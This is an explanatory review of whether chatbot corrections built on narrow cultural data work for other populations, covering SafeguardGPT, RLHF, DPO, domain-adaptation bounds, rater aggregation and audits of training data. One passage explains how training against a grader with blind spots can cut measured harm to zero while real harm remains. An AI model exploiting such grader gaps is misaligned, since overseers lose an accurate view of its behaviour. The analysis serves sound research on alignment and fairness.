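# Cultural and social representativeness of chatbot training data, and whether behaviour corrections carry over to other populations

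## The claim, the corrections and the terms

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude answers messages by predicting text one small piece at a time. Its developers first train it on a very large collection of writing, then use example answers, ratings and rewards to change how it behaves. Much of this second stage is meant to correct faults, such as abusing or flattering people or refusing harmless questions. The writing and ratings come mostly from a few countries, languages and social groups, but people use chatbots almost everywhere. Researchers have begun to ask whether corrections based on this material work for the people it leaves out.

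*Towards Healthy AI* (Lin, Cecchi and colleagues, 2023) gave an early answer. It proposed a method for correcting manipulative chatbots and listed the collection of better data among its future tasks. "Diverse and representative datasets" covering many social and cultural contexts "would be essential to improve the generalizability of the framework", according to the paper, which reported no experiment on the point. The claim can be read in two ways. On the strict reading, a correction built on narrow data will not work for other people, and one clear success would refute the claim. On the looser reading, broader data merely help, and the useful questions are how much they help and whom.

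A correction is any procedure meant to stop a chatbot's unwanted behaviour, through further training or feedback during use. Its source population is the people whose text or judgements went into it, and its target population is the people among whom the corrected chatbot has to work. Carry-over is how well a correction works outside its source population.

### SafeguardGPT and its one test

Lin and colleagues called their correction SafeguardGPT. It uses four language models with different instructions, named Chatbot, User, Therapist and Critic. The User model writes a message and the Chatbot model drafts a reply. The draft goes first to the Therapist model, which comments on anything harmful in it, and the Chatbot and Therapist may exchange several rounds of messages. The Chatbot model then writes a final reply with that exchange in its input, and only this version reaches the User. Afterwards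 the Critic model scores the conversation. A human moderator can pause the process and question the Chatbot, but the design also runs without one. The scores could in principle serve as rewards for further training, but in the version that Lin and colleagues tried, the whole effect came from text in the model's input.

They tested it on a single conversation, using four instances of ChatGPT running GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. OpenAI had already trained many bad habits out of the model, so they instructed the Chatbot instance to be a little narcissistic. When asked about hobbies, it first replied that it loved talking about itself. After the exchange with the Therapist instance, it mentioned its own interests only in passing and asked about the user's. The Critic instance received both versions together. On scales from 0 to 100, it gave the first version 70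 for manipulation, 50 for gaslighting (making people doubt their own perceptions) and 90 for narcissism, and the second version 0 on all three. The gaslighting score of 50 is odd, since nothing in a boast about hobbies makes anyone doubt their perceptions. It suggests that the Critic's scores reflected a general negative judgement of the reply more than three distinct faults.

None of this shows whether corrections carry over to other populations. No human rated either reply, and the conversation was in English. One instruction introduced the fault and further instructions removed it, so the test reveals little about habits that a chatbot learns from its training data. The Critic, the Chatbot and the Therapist were the same model, so they shared the same learned standard for what counts as self-absorbed. The Therapist's instruction also named the faults that the Critic would score. Above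 all, Lin and colleagues never varied the data. A test of their claim would need the same correction built once from narrow and once from broad material, and judges from outside the narrow source population.

### Where people's words and judgements enter

Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, is a convenient example of how developers build a chatbot because its makers published the data for every stage. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a first stage, pretraining, on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from crawled sources, including academic PDFs. The models were then trained on a further 100 billion tokens of selected material to improve mathematics, code and question answering, and finally on long documents so that they could handle long inputs. For the larger model, all this took about 47 days, and post-training,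 the later stages that shape behaviour, took about nine.

After pretraining alone, a model continues text instead of answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large Llama model that received the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplied the right name, then went on to gambling legislation, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. The people who wrote its pretraining text were not writing for a chatbot, and nobody selected them to represent anyone. In post-training, people contribute more deliberately. They write prompts and example answers, compare replies, draft the rules that raters follow, and build the tests used to decide whether a version is good enough.

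Other models now do much of this work. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), two Chinese models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the roughly 2.3 million worked examples behind the reasoning version of Olmo 3. The conversational version drew on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, and GPT models judged some of its comparisons. People still contribute to some training data. A list of sources in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) attributes 302,406 of about 2.1 million training examples to WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT. Lambert thinks that, across the field, models have largely replaced people as writers of example answers, but leading companies still prize human comparisons and benchmarks still need human authors. This makes a source population hard to name. An answer written by GPT-4 depends on both the people who wrote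 its pretraining text and the raters OpenAI hired, and outsiders know little about either group.

### The main corrections

Fine-tuning on examples is the simplest correction method. Developers collect prompts with good replies, such as an insult with a calm answer, and train the model to predict each reply token by token, as in pretraining. The model learns to imitate these replies, most reliably when a new prompt resembles those it has seen. Lambert reports that methods based on comparisons generalise far better across domains. Domains here are kinds of task, however, so a correction that carries over from cookery questions to legal ones may still not carry over from American users to Indian ones.

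Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a model that can already answer questions. Raters, the people who judge replies, see two answers to one prompt and mark which is better, often on a five- or eight-point scale that developers then reduce to a plain choice. These records are preference data. Developers use them to train a reward model, which gives any reply r a single score s(r) such that

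P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B))).

If 73 of every 100 raters prefer reply A to reply B, the reward model learns to score A about 1 point higher, a gap that corresponds to a 73% chance that a rater prefers A. The scores don't record who the other 27 raters were. Finally, the chatbot generates many replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

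The raters are mostly professional workers recruited by data companies, and they follow detailed written instructions from the buyer. Lambert says a typical contract lasts about six weeks and a smaller one costs about half a million dollars. Lambert also lists open questions in the field, including how many people it takes to represent a population suitably and whether raters express their own values or those in the instructions.

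Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in May 2023, uses the same pairs of preferred and rejected replies as RLHF but needs no separate reward model. For each pair, the algorithm calculates how much more likely the preferred reply has become relative to a frozen copy of the starting model, subtracts the same quantity for the rejected reply, and adjusts the model to increase the difference. A constant in the formula controls how far the model can move from the copy. DPO needs less computing power than RLHF and is simpler to run, which helped it spread among open models. It doesn't change whose judgement counts, because the pairs come from the same raters.

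Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers also use a model to compare replies. They write principles, for instance that a reply should not encourage violence, and the model picks whichever of two replies fits them better. These choices become preference data. The best-known version, Anthropic's Constitutional AI, adds an earlier step in which the model criticises and rewrites its own replies under the principles, and developers fine-tune it on the results. Lin and colleagues considered this similar to SafeguardGPT, which also relies on a model's feedback but starts from therapy rather than a fixed list of rules. People still influence the outcome because they choose and word the principles, and because the judging model applies a word like "respectful" according to the texts and ratings it was trained on.

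Developers can correct a chatbot's behaviour during use, without changing the model, by placing instructions ahead of the user's message. These might ask for modesty or attention to local customs. In SafeguardGPT, a more elaborate version, a second model writes new advice for every reply. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on culture in language technology, found more than 70 papers that proposed some system of this kind. The approach is limited because instructions can only draw on what the model learned in training, so asking for Amharic manners achieves little if the training data contained almost no examples of them.

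Developers combine these methods in different orders. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that OLMo 2 went through fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning that rewarded automatically checkable results, such as a correct sum. The Swiss model Apertus 1.5 had reinforcement learning before DPO and a separate alignment stage at the end, and one variant of Olmo 3 skipped fine-tuning. A finding about DPO in one model therefore reflects DPO's effect on top of that model's earlier training.

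### Language, country, culture and social group

Researchers usually define a target population by language or country because those categories already exist. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 90 papers on culture in language models and found that none explicitly defined culture. As a proxy for it, 37 of the papers used region, 35 used language and 17 used both. In a larger, later collection, Chakraborty and colleagues found that makers of cultural datasets still rely more on coarse proxies than on established social science frameworks.

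Language and nationality are poor stand-ins for culture. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives the example of a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca and a patient in Buenos Aires, who all write Spanish but differ in their health beliefs, clinical norms and available resources. Language labels also usually denote a standard variety, so data labelled "Arabic" may contain little of what people speak at home in Casablanca. Countries are political units, and *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) points out that many researchers who use nationality acknowledge in their limitations that nations are not culturally uniform.

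Culture is harder to define, but it is roughly the way of life, values and shared assumptions that set one group of people apart from others. Adilazuarda and colleagues stress that everyone belongs to several cultures at once, through religion, profession, region, class and politics, and that the situation determines which of them matters. A social group is simply a set of people who share an attribute, such as age, income or caste. Adilazuarda and colleagues found that researchers seldom study caste, which they put down to researchers following Western debates about diversity when choosing attributes.

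Chatbots, too, respond differently to the language of a prompt than to a country named in it. *CULEMO* (2025), a test of whether models can predict how people in different countries would feel about an event, compared prompts that named the country with prompts that only used its language. Naming the country raised accuracy by 21% for GPT-4 in Hindi and by 9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Amharic, but by only 1% for GPT-4 in Spanish. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) measured how individualist three models' answers were. Stating a country made all three models' answers less individualist, by 0.5 to 1.2 standard deviations, and was the strongest influence. In Claude, the local language had a further effect. These sizes are rough because the baseline was only American prompts in English. Still, a researcher who translates test questions into Hindi tests how a chatbot responds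 to the language, and can only assume that the results hold for a population in India.

### What "representative" can mean

Lin and colleagues rely most on the remaining term, "representative". In four papers from 1979 and 1980, the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller sorted the ways writers used "representative sample", and *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) applied their list to machine learning. Some writers use the phrase to praise a sample without giving evidence. Others use it to introduce a sampling method that they go on to specify, or to mean that no selective force favoured some people over others. Three further senses describe the sample itself, and they call for different kinds of sample.

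A miniature is a sample with the same proportions as the population. If 2% of a country's adults speak a minority language, 10 of 500 raters should speak it. Matching several attributes at once is harder. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite an attempt to balance ImageNet, a collection of pictures, that could balance only one attribute at a time because there were too few images for combinations such as race and gender. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, consider a match on every variable at once impossible even in principle.

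Coverage requires only that every relevant group be present, in any number. A researcher might recruit 100 speakers of the minority language among the 500, enough to learn something about them. A plain average over all 500 would then no longer reflect the country, so the researcher would have to weight the answers to get one that does.

A case can be called representative because it is typical of the whole. Chasalow and Levy recount how Robert and Helen Lynd chose Muncie, Indiana, for *Middletown*, their 1929 study of American life. The Lynds wanted a city as representative as possible, yet they favoured Muncie partly for its small Black and foreign-born population, and then left Black residents out of their results. Readers took the book as a portrait of the nation. A chatbot developer who asks one colleague from Lagos what Nigerians find rude is also treating a single case as typical of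 the whole.

Representativeness also has a political meaning, which no sampling scheme can supply. A representative may resemble the people represented, but may also have authority from them or special knowledge on their behalf. Chasalow and Levy illustrate the difference with the volunteers who reported on harvests to the United States Department of Agriculture from the 1860s. The department valued them for their judgement, precisely because they were unlike other farmers. When it later asked farmers to report only on their own fields, it needed reporters who resembled other farmers, and being unusual became a defect. Similarly, a rater in Nairobi may resemble other Kenyans in every measured respect without any Kenyan having chosen that person to decide how a chatbot should speak.

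Chasalow and Levy conclude that "representative" can "rarely stand alone", and that one must always ask of whom. *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) formally treats representativeness as a relation between a sample and a population, which can hold for one variable and not for another. A larger sample drawn from a list that omits some people still omits them. Lin and colleagues' "wide range of social and cultural contexts" comes closest to representativeness in the sense of coverage, but they named no population to be covered. They also proposed training their models on quite different materials, including psychotherapy transcripts, forum posts and online ratings, each of which leaves out different people. Psychotherapy transcripts from every country that has psychotherapists, for example, would still leave out people who have never seen one.

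## Theory: when a correction learned from one population fails in another

Leaving people out of a dataset hurts them only if the correction then fails them more often than it fails others. Two numbers matter for each group. One is its share of the people who use the chatbot, and the other is how often the corrected chatbot still misbehaves towards its members, by their own standards. The expected harm is a sum over the groups g:

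harm in use = sum of t(g) × e(g)

Here t(g) is the group's share of the target population and e(g) is its error rate. Errors include needless refusals as well as abuse, and a fuller version would weight each error by its severity. Training minimises a sum of the same form with different weights:

error in training = sum of q(g) × e(g)

where q(g) is the group's share of the dataset. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, analysed such weighted sums for programs that learn from several sources at once. Ordinary training counts every example equally, so the weights are simply the proportions in which the developers happened to collect the data.

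Suppose that 95% of a dataset comes from group A and 5% from group B, but the two groups use the chatbot equally. After training, the chatbot errs in 5% of A's conversations and 30% of B's. The overall error rate is then 6.25% on the developers' data but 17.5% among users. The difference of 11.25 points equals the shortfall in B's share of the dataset (45 points) multiplied by the gap between the two groups' error rates (25 points). The two overall rates would match if the chatbot erred equally often with both groups, or if each group's share of the dataset matched its share of use.

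Each group's share of the dataset also affects what the model learns. Suppose a change lowers A's error rate by 1 point and raises B's by 10. With the dataset's shares, the training error falls by 0.45 points, so training favours the change, but harm among users rises by 4.5 points. A flexible model that can tell from the conversation which group it is serving may avoid this trade-off and reduce both error rates. B's small share then matters mainly because it gives the model little data about B to learn from.

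If the data includes examples from B, developers can count them more heavily, but this makes the result less certain. In Ben-David and colleagues' formula, giving half the total weight to B's 500 examples out of 10,000 leaves the estimated error about as uncertain as if it came from 1,900 equally weighted examples.

### Four sources of error

The simplest reason for a high error rate in a group is that the training data lack the inputs its members produce. If a correction is built from English insults, its data include none in Yoruba, and perhaps none that rely on a proverb or exaggerated politeness. The same problem arises within one language. In the Amazon reviews that Ben-David and colleagues used, one customer complained of a book's "pedestrian writing" and another of a fryer's defective lid. A program trained to recognise complaints in book reviews misses many of the words that mark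 a complaint about kitchenware.

Models can nonetheless handle some inputs they never saw in training. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small Llama model to choose each answer to American survey questions as often as the respondents had. Training cut the average gap between the model's answers and the public's from 0.22 to 0.12 on the training questions and to 0.13 on questions Jo had held back, so nearly all the improvement carried over. On other topics, the result depended on how closely they were related to the training topic, as politics is to trust in institutions. More data of the same kind can therefore fix this failure if they contain the missing inputs or something close to them, but more English insults would add little. If people agree in their judgements, developers can translate the examples they have and keep the labels.

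Two populations may also judge the same reply differently. Blunt advice to leave a marriage might seem sensible to most of one group and offensive to most of another. In that case, translating labelled examples copies one group's judgements into the other's language, and collecting more ratings from the source population only measures that population's opinion more precisely. Ratings from the target population would reveal the disagreement, but they would not settle which opinion a single chatbot should follow.

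A model can learn the right rule but lack the facts to apply it. A chatbot trained to avoid slurs may still repeat a local one if its training data never showed that the word was a slur. A chatbot trained to direct suicidal users to nearby help needs the name of a local service to do this for a user in Lusaka. Preference data are a poor remedy, because a rating marks a reply as worse without supplying the missing fact. If none of the model's replies names the right service, raters have no good reply to prefer. Developers have to add texts or example answers that contain the fact to the training data, or let the chatbot look it up.

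Finally, the grader may have the same gaps as the model it corrects. Suppose that a chatbot gives harmful replies in 30% of group B's conversations and that its grader detects one in three of them, so the measured rate is 10%. Training against the grader's verdicts can bring the measured rate down to zero while 20% of the conversations remain harmful. SafeguardGPT is an extreme case because one model serves as chatbot, therapist and critic, but milder cases are easy to find even in research on fairness between groups. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to simulate the human raters and later to judge the results. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) used one model's predictions of group opinion both for the training rewards and as the standard for the final scores. More verdicts from the same grader would repeat its omissions, so detecting them takes judges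 from the target population who had no part in the training.

### A bound on the error in a new population

Domain adaptation is the branch of machine learning concerned with programs that learn from one kind of data and then have to work on another. Ben-David and colleagues considered a rule h that sorts inputs into two classes, which could be harmful and acceptable replies. A population has its own mix of inputs and its own way of labelling them, meaning the probability that its members would call a given input harmful. Let S(h) be the rule's error rate in the source population and T(h) its error rate in the target population. Their simplest result is

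T(h) ≤ S(h) + d + j.

The distance d measures how differently the two populations' inputs are distributed. The term j is the gap between the two populations' judgements of the same inputs, averaged over the source's inputs or the target's, whichever gives the smaller number. If d is 0.08, j is 0.10 and a rule errs on 5% of the source's inputs, it errs on at most 23% of the target's.

This version is hard to use, because d counts every difference between the inputs, including those that make no difference to the rule. It also can't be estimated reliably from a limited sample. The main theorem replaces both terms:

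T(h) ≤ S(h) + ½D + λ

plus an allowance for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow. To find D, take any two rules that the program could have learned and count how often they disagree on the source's inputs and on the target's. D is twice the largest difference between these two frequencies, over all pairs of rules. The last term, λ, belongs to the single rule that does best in both populations together, and is the sum of its two error rates. If even that rule does badly, Ben-David and colleagues conclude, training on the source alone gives no hope of a good result in the target.

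Researchers can approximate D without any labels by training a second program to distinguish source texts from target texts. The worse it does, the closer the two populations' inputs are. Estimating λ, however, requires judgements from the target population, and anyone with enough of those would have little need for a rule learned from another population. A developer with millions of messages in Hindi but no Hindi-speaking raters can therefore measure how much the messages differ from the source texts, but not whether their writers would agree with the American raters.

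Missing inputs contribute to D. Differing judgements contribute to λ, as does missing knowledge, since a model that lacks a fact may have no good rule available. The bound does not cover the shared grader, because the theorem assumes that each population's labels are its true judgements.

The theorem gives only an upper bound on the error. In the tests on Amazon reviews with clothing as the target, the distance term alone exceeded one half for books and for DVDs, so the bound guaranteed nothing better than guessing. The actual errors still rose with distance, as the theory suggests. Because chatbots write text rather than sort it into two classes, the theorem applies most directly to reward models and harm filters. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) found that later bounds combine the same kinds of term.

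Ben-David and colleagues also worked out when more source data stop helping. With values close to those of the review problem, a program with 3,130 labelled examples from the target would do better to ignore the source data, even if there were an infinite amount. More source data cannot remove the error that comes from the difference between the populations. The threshold depends on the size of that difference and on the complexity of the rules, so a chatbot developer cannot use this figure as an exact guide.

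### Who rates, and how the ratings combine

Suppose that 10% of group A and 60% of group B call a certain reply harmful. In a pool of raters that is 90% A and 10% B, the share who call it harmful is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60% = 15%. In an evenly split pool the share is 35%, so the reply passes a majority vote in both cases.

| Share of B in the pool | Raters who call the reply harmful | Majority verdict |
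|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | acceptable |
| 50% | 35% | acceptable |
| 80% | 50% | tie |
| 100% | 60% | harmful |

Sampling and aggregation are therefore separate problems. Recruiting more of group B corrects the sample, but it doesn't change the majority-vote label until B makes up over 80% of the pool. An average changes with the mix, so a developer who blocks every reply that more than 30% of raters call harmful would pass this reply with the first pool and block it with the second. But the average of 35% matches neither group's rate, and the separate rates of 10% and 60% can be recovered only if the dataset records each rater's group. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on all the ratings behaved differently from models trained on majority votes.

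The same thing happens when raters compare two replies. Suppose every rater who calls the original reply harmful prefers a milder one, and the rest prefer the original. A reward model trained on the first pool scores the original about 1.7 points higher than the milder reply, and one trained on the even pool scores it about 0.6 points higher. A chatbot strongly optimised for either model's score will still give the original reply.

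A chatbot that varies its replies in proportion to the scores would behave differently. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, proved that such a chatbot, trained on anonymous comparisons, has the same average effect on people's welfare as one that picks a rater at random for each question and gives the reply that rater prefers. In the example, it would give the milder reply 15% of the time after training on the first pool and 35% after training on the second. The proof assumes that the questions in training match those in use, and that the value each person places on a reply is a weighted sum of the reply's features. Under those assumptions, the people who recruit the raters also decide how much each group's preferences count.

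The example also shows how much error comes from giving everyone the same verdict. "Acceptable" is wrong for 10% of A and 60% of B, a total of 70 percentage points, and "harmful" is wrong for 90% and 40%, a total of 130. If this were the only reply, λ would therefore be 0.7. Separate verdicts for the two groups would reduce the total to 50 points. The other 20 points come from using a single verdict, and no dataset, however representative, can remove them. The 50 points come from disagreement within each group, so dividing people into A and B doesn't reduce them.

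### What preference learning does with groups it cannot see

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that influences a rater's judgement but isn't an input to the reward model, including the rater's nationality, income, mood and instructions. They imagine a university admissions chatbot that learns from its customers, most of whom are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American subsidy for poorer students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which is slightly more convenient for the majority but means that some of the other customers never find out how they could afford to study.

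Suppose 80% of customers are well off and each lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20% each gain 10 points. The average benefit of including the information is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, so a chatbot that maximised average benefit would include it. But when customers compare replies with and without the information, only 20% prefer the reply that includes it. Each choice shows which reply is better for that rater but not by how much, so pooling the choices hides how much more the minority stands to gain.

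Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained on such a pool ranks replies by their Borda count, which is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers a reply to a randomly chosen alternative. This matches the ranking by average benefit if the variation that hidden context causes in people's opinions has the same distribution for every reply and is independent between replies. Ordinary carelessness might meet that condition, but group differences usually don't, because they concern particular replies. They also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from anonymous comparisons, even from an unlimited number of them.

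*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO has the same property. In its example, readers fall into three equally large groups. One strongly favours long summaries, another strongly favours short ones, and the third slightly prefers a medium length. Short and long summaries are each worth more to readers on average than medium ones, but DPO ranks medium first because it narrowly wins more of its comparisons.

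The outcome also depends on which replies developers choose to compare. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally large groups have opposite favourites among three replies. Raising the third reply's share of the comparisons from 2% to 4% changes which group's favourite DPO ranks higher. This reversal requires no change in anyone's opinion, and unlimited data would not prevent it. They found similar reversals using preferences estimated from American survey answers about buying electric cars. A developer could therefore recruit a perfectly representative pool of raters and still favour one group through the choice of replies to compare.

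*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares the best average benefit any chatbot could deliver with what each training method achieves in the worst case. For RLHF and DPO, the shortfall can grow as raters more reliably choose what benefits them. That growth can be exponential when training must also keep the model close to its starting point, as it does in practice. Nash learning, an alternative, looks for a mixture of replies that no other mixture beats in head-to-head comparisons. Its worst case is the best that any method can guarantee when each rater makes one comparison. Because these are constructed worst cases, they show that no guarantee exists but not how large the loss usually is. The analysis also assumes that a chatbot's raters are a fair sample of its users, which they seldom are.

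### Max-min and its cost

Under the max-min rule, the best option is the one that gives the worst-served group the best result, regardless of the average. The earlier reply was acceptable to 90% of A and 40% of B. If a milder reply is acceptable to 70% of A and 65% of B, it is the max-min choice whatever the sizes of the groups, because 65% is better than 40%. Switching to it lowers satisfaction in A, and the smaller B is, the more people that affects. In a population that is 90% A, average satisfaction falls from 85% to 69.5%. In an evenly divided population it rises from 65% to 67.5%, so max-min and the average favour the same reply.

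Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues turned the rule into a training method. It requires data on which comparisons came from the same rater, but not on which group the rater belongs to. The algorithm starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the model that best explains that rater's choices, retrains each model on its assigned raters, and repeats the assignment and retraining. It then trains the chatbot, using at each step whichever reward model currently gives the chatbot the lowest score.

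They first measured how a single reward model's accuracy changed as one group came to outnumber the other. When the groups were equal in size, the model correctly predicted 70% of the choices of the group that would become the minority. This fell to 49%, about the level of guessing, when the majority had twice as many raters, and to 42% at ten to one. Accuracy for the majority rose from 67% to 72%. They then compared the trained chatbots' replies with those of the starting model. Judged by the minority's preferences, chatbots given ordinary training on ten-to-one pools won 45% to 46% of comparisons, while those given max-min training won 56% to 60%. Max-min training lowered the win rate judged by the majority's preferences by at most about one percentage point compared with any of the ordinary versions.

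Such a small downside would be good news, but GPT-4 simulated both groups by following two sets of instructions, and it also judged the outcome on only 50 test prompts. The two groups' wishes may also have been easy to reconcile. In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, one group wanted cheerful film reviews and the other wanted short ones, and a review can be both. There may be no such solution when one group finds a reply harmful and the other finds it useful. In *APPA*, Srewa and colleagues found that training on the worst-served country alone lowered the average across countries when models had to rank answers to international survey questions.

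Wojtowicz and colleagues studied a gentler form of the rule, which maximises average welfare but lets nobody fall below a floor. They showed that a floor amounts to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. Using preferences estimated from 2,387 people's choices between chatbot replies, they found that ordinary RLHF left some of these people worse off than a model choosing at random. A floor removed this harm, but average welfare fell further the higher they set it. A small number of people with unusual preferences accounted for most of that fall.

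Shirali and colleagues raise a more basic objection to max-min. Comparisons show only how much better one reply is than another for the same group, so adding 100 points to all of B's scores would leave every predicted choice unchanged but would change which group counts as the worst served. Averages avoid this problem because adding a constant raises every reply's average equally. Max-min needs a common zero, such as the share of people who find a reply acceptable, or the floor's comparison with a model that chooses at random. Choosing that zero requires a judgement about fairness that preference data don't contain.

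### When narrow data are enough

Narrow data need not fail. Ben-David and colleagues chose their examples from tasks where people largely agree. Most users have the same idea of spam, and words of praise are positive in reviews of both novels and saucepans. For the reviews, they treated λ as negligible. Many chatbot corrections may also rest on judgements that people largely share. Hardly anyone wants a chatbot to threaten them, so raters from a single city could probably supply all the judgements needed to correct that behaviour.

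The model must also represent meaning in much the same way across languages. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers before it produces a reply. If a threat in English and its translation into Swahili produce nearly the same numbers, a correction that acts on those numbers will affect both. The distance between the populations, measured in the model's representation, is then small. Because people agree, λ is small too, so a low error rate in English guarantees a low one in Swahili, even if the correction's data includes no Swahili speakers. Ben-David and colleagues proved a tighter bound for the case where an absent population resembles a mixture of those present.

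Both conditions have to hold. If the model represents meaning alike for two populations but the people judge differently, the correction carries over and produces the wrong behaviour. For example, a chatbot that American raters have taught to soften its criticism will also soften it for people who find that evasive. Similar internal representations do not guarantee accuracy either. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites an experiment on a network trained to represent two domains alike. The best single rule for both domains had a much higher error using that network's representations than using those of an ordinary pretrained network. Removing the differences between domains can remove information that the task requires. For example, a model that represented the German "du" and "Sie" identically could not learn when the familiar form is rude.

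### Predictions

If a correction fails because its training examples lack inputs from the second population, its effect should weaken as prompts become less like those examples, and translating the examples while keeping their original labels should restore most of the effect. If it fails because the two populations judge replies differently, translation should not help. People from the two populations should then disagree about the same reply even when they read it in the same language, and replacing some raters with people from the second population should change a chatbot more than adding more raters like the existing ones.

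Missing knowledge is the easiest cause to test for. A chatbot that knows the rule but lacks a fact needed to apply it should behave well once the prompt states that fact. If the cause is a shared grader, the grader's scores should improve much more than ratings from people in the target population, and the gap should be largest for groups that are scarce in the grader's training data.

Replacing an unbalanced pool of raters with a balanced one should change models trained on all the individual ratings, but it should have little effect on models trained on majority votes, except on replies where opinion is almost evenly split.

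The case for narrow data also implies that corrections of faults nearly everyone condemns should carry over almost fully to languages the model represents well, while corrections that depend on manners, politics or religion should carry over less well by the target population's own standards. If researchers found that both kinds carried over equally well by those standards, differing judgements would matter much less in practice than in theory.

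## Audits of what training data contain and who labelled them

Missing inputs and missing facts both start with what developers put into the training data. Researchers can audit public data by counting what is there and what filters removed, and by checking who wrote or rated the material. Such an audit describes the population a behaviour correction came from before anyone tests the correction.

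### Cultural content from stage to stage

*The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) is a large audit of training data by Cohere Labs, the research arm of the Canadian AI company Cohere. The team used Cohere's language model Command A to tag 5.6 million items from ten public datasets by subject, place and cultural category, and to tag prompts by task as well. An item counts as cultural if it concerns a society's customs or values, conduct in a social situation, or stereotypes about a group, or if it makes even a passing reference to something like a local currency. A request to add up the cost of an Indian wedding in rupees therefore counts as cultural, but a request for facts about Mount Everest does not.

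| Dataset | Kind of data | Items tagged | Cultural share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | web pages for pretraining | 860,000 | 65% |
| Dolci Instruct | example answers for fine-tuning | 1.51 million | 12% |
| UltraFeedback | preference data with a model as judge | 62,000 | 18% |
| OpenThoughts | worked examples of reasoning | 110,000 | under 1% |
| Aya | prompts and answers from an international community | 134,000 | 68% |
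| PRISM | preference data from an international group of people | 8,000 | 50% |
| ShareLM | conversations that chatbot users donated | 2.91 million | 24% |

The first four rows follow the usual order of training, and the paper's title refers to the drop after pretraining. The decline is uneven, since the paper's figures put UltraFeedback six points above Dolci, even though its text describes UltraFeedback as less cultural. The four datasets come from separate projects, so they do not represent the training stages of any one model.

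Much of the drop in cultural share comes from mathematics and code, which make up 0.1% of the CulturaX sample, 50% of the Dolci sample and 93% of OpenThoughts. Without them, Dolci's cultural share would be 21% instead of 12%. UltraFeedback has a higher cultural share than Dolci because only 9% of it is mathematics or code, although its humanities prompts are less often cultural than Dolci's (36% versus 49%).

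If each subject in Dolci had the same share of cultural content as in CulturaX, Dolci's overall share would be 35%. By this estimate, the different mix of subjects accounts for about 30 points of the 53-point gap between the two datasets. Lower shares within subjects account for the other 23, though some of that difference may come from the counting method. Sahu and colleagues tagged whole web pages for pretraining but only the prompts for later stages, and a long page is more likely to mention a festival or a local dish.

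Tagging only the prompts also misses cultural assumptions in the answers. Someone may ask how to tell a manager that a plan is bad without naming a country, but any answer assumes something about how employees speak to managers. Those assumptions come from whoever wrote or rated the answer. For correcting a chatbot's manners, prompts like this may matter more than prompts about festivals.

About 24% of the prompts that real users donated to ShareLM were cultural, twice the share in Dolci. This is only a rough guide to demand, and the exact ratio means little, because people who donate their conversations are not a representative sample of users. Dolci's true share is probably even lower than 12%, though, because Sahu and colleagues left its coding and tool-use sections out of their sample.

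### More languages, more places

Sahu and colleagues also recalculated the figures for each dataset as they added one language at a time, starting with the largest. The number of different places in the cultural items kept rising, but the share of items that were cultural levelled off.

Adding a language hardly changes the average share of cultural text, because text in the new language is also a mixture of news, recipes, product descriptions and so on. But each language does add places of its own. Among cultural Amharic texts with an identifiable place, 73% concern Ethiopia, which seldom appears in English collections. Translation adds neither culture nor places, since an American arithmetic problem remains American in Amharic. Aya has a high share of cultural text because its organisers asked speakers of many languages to write their own prompts.

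Training data in more languages cover more places, but still not in proportion. India is the most frequent place in both CulturaX and Dolci. The 50 most frequent places in CulturaX include only one each from Africa, South America and North America. Of the cultural texts in Spanish, 32% are about Spain and 13% about Mexico, although Mexico has far more Spanish speakers. These figures are based on what a text is about, not who wrote it, so a British guidebook to Kerala counts towards India.

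### How reliable the tags are

Sahu and colleagues checked the tags by having three native speakers label 100 prompts in each of several languages. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Annotators agreed much better about places than about the cultural category, where alpha was mostly about 0.3, ranging from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean. The tagging model's agreement with the majority of annotators on the cultural category ranged from 0.11 in traditional Chinese to 0.61 in Hindi.

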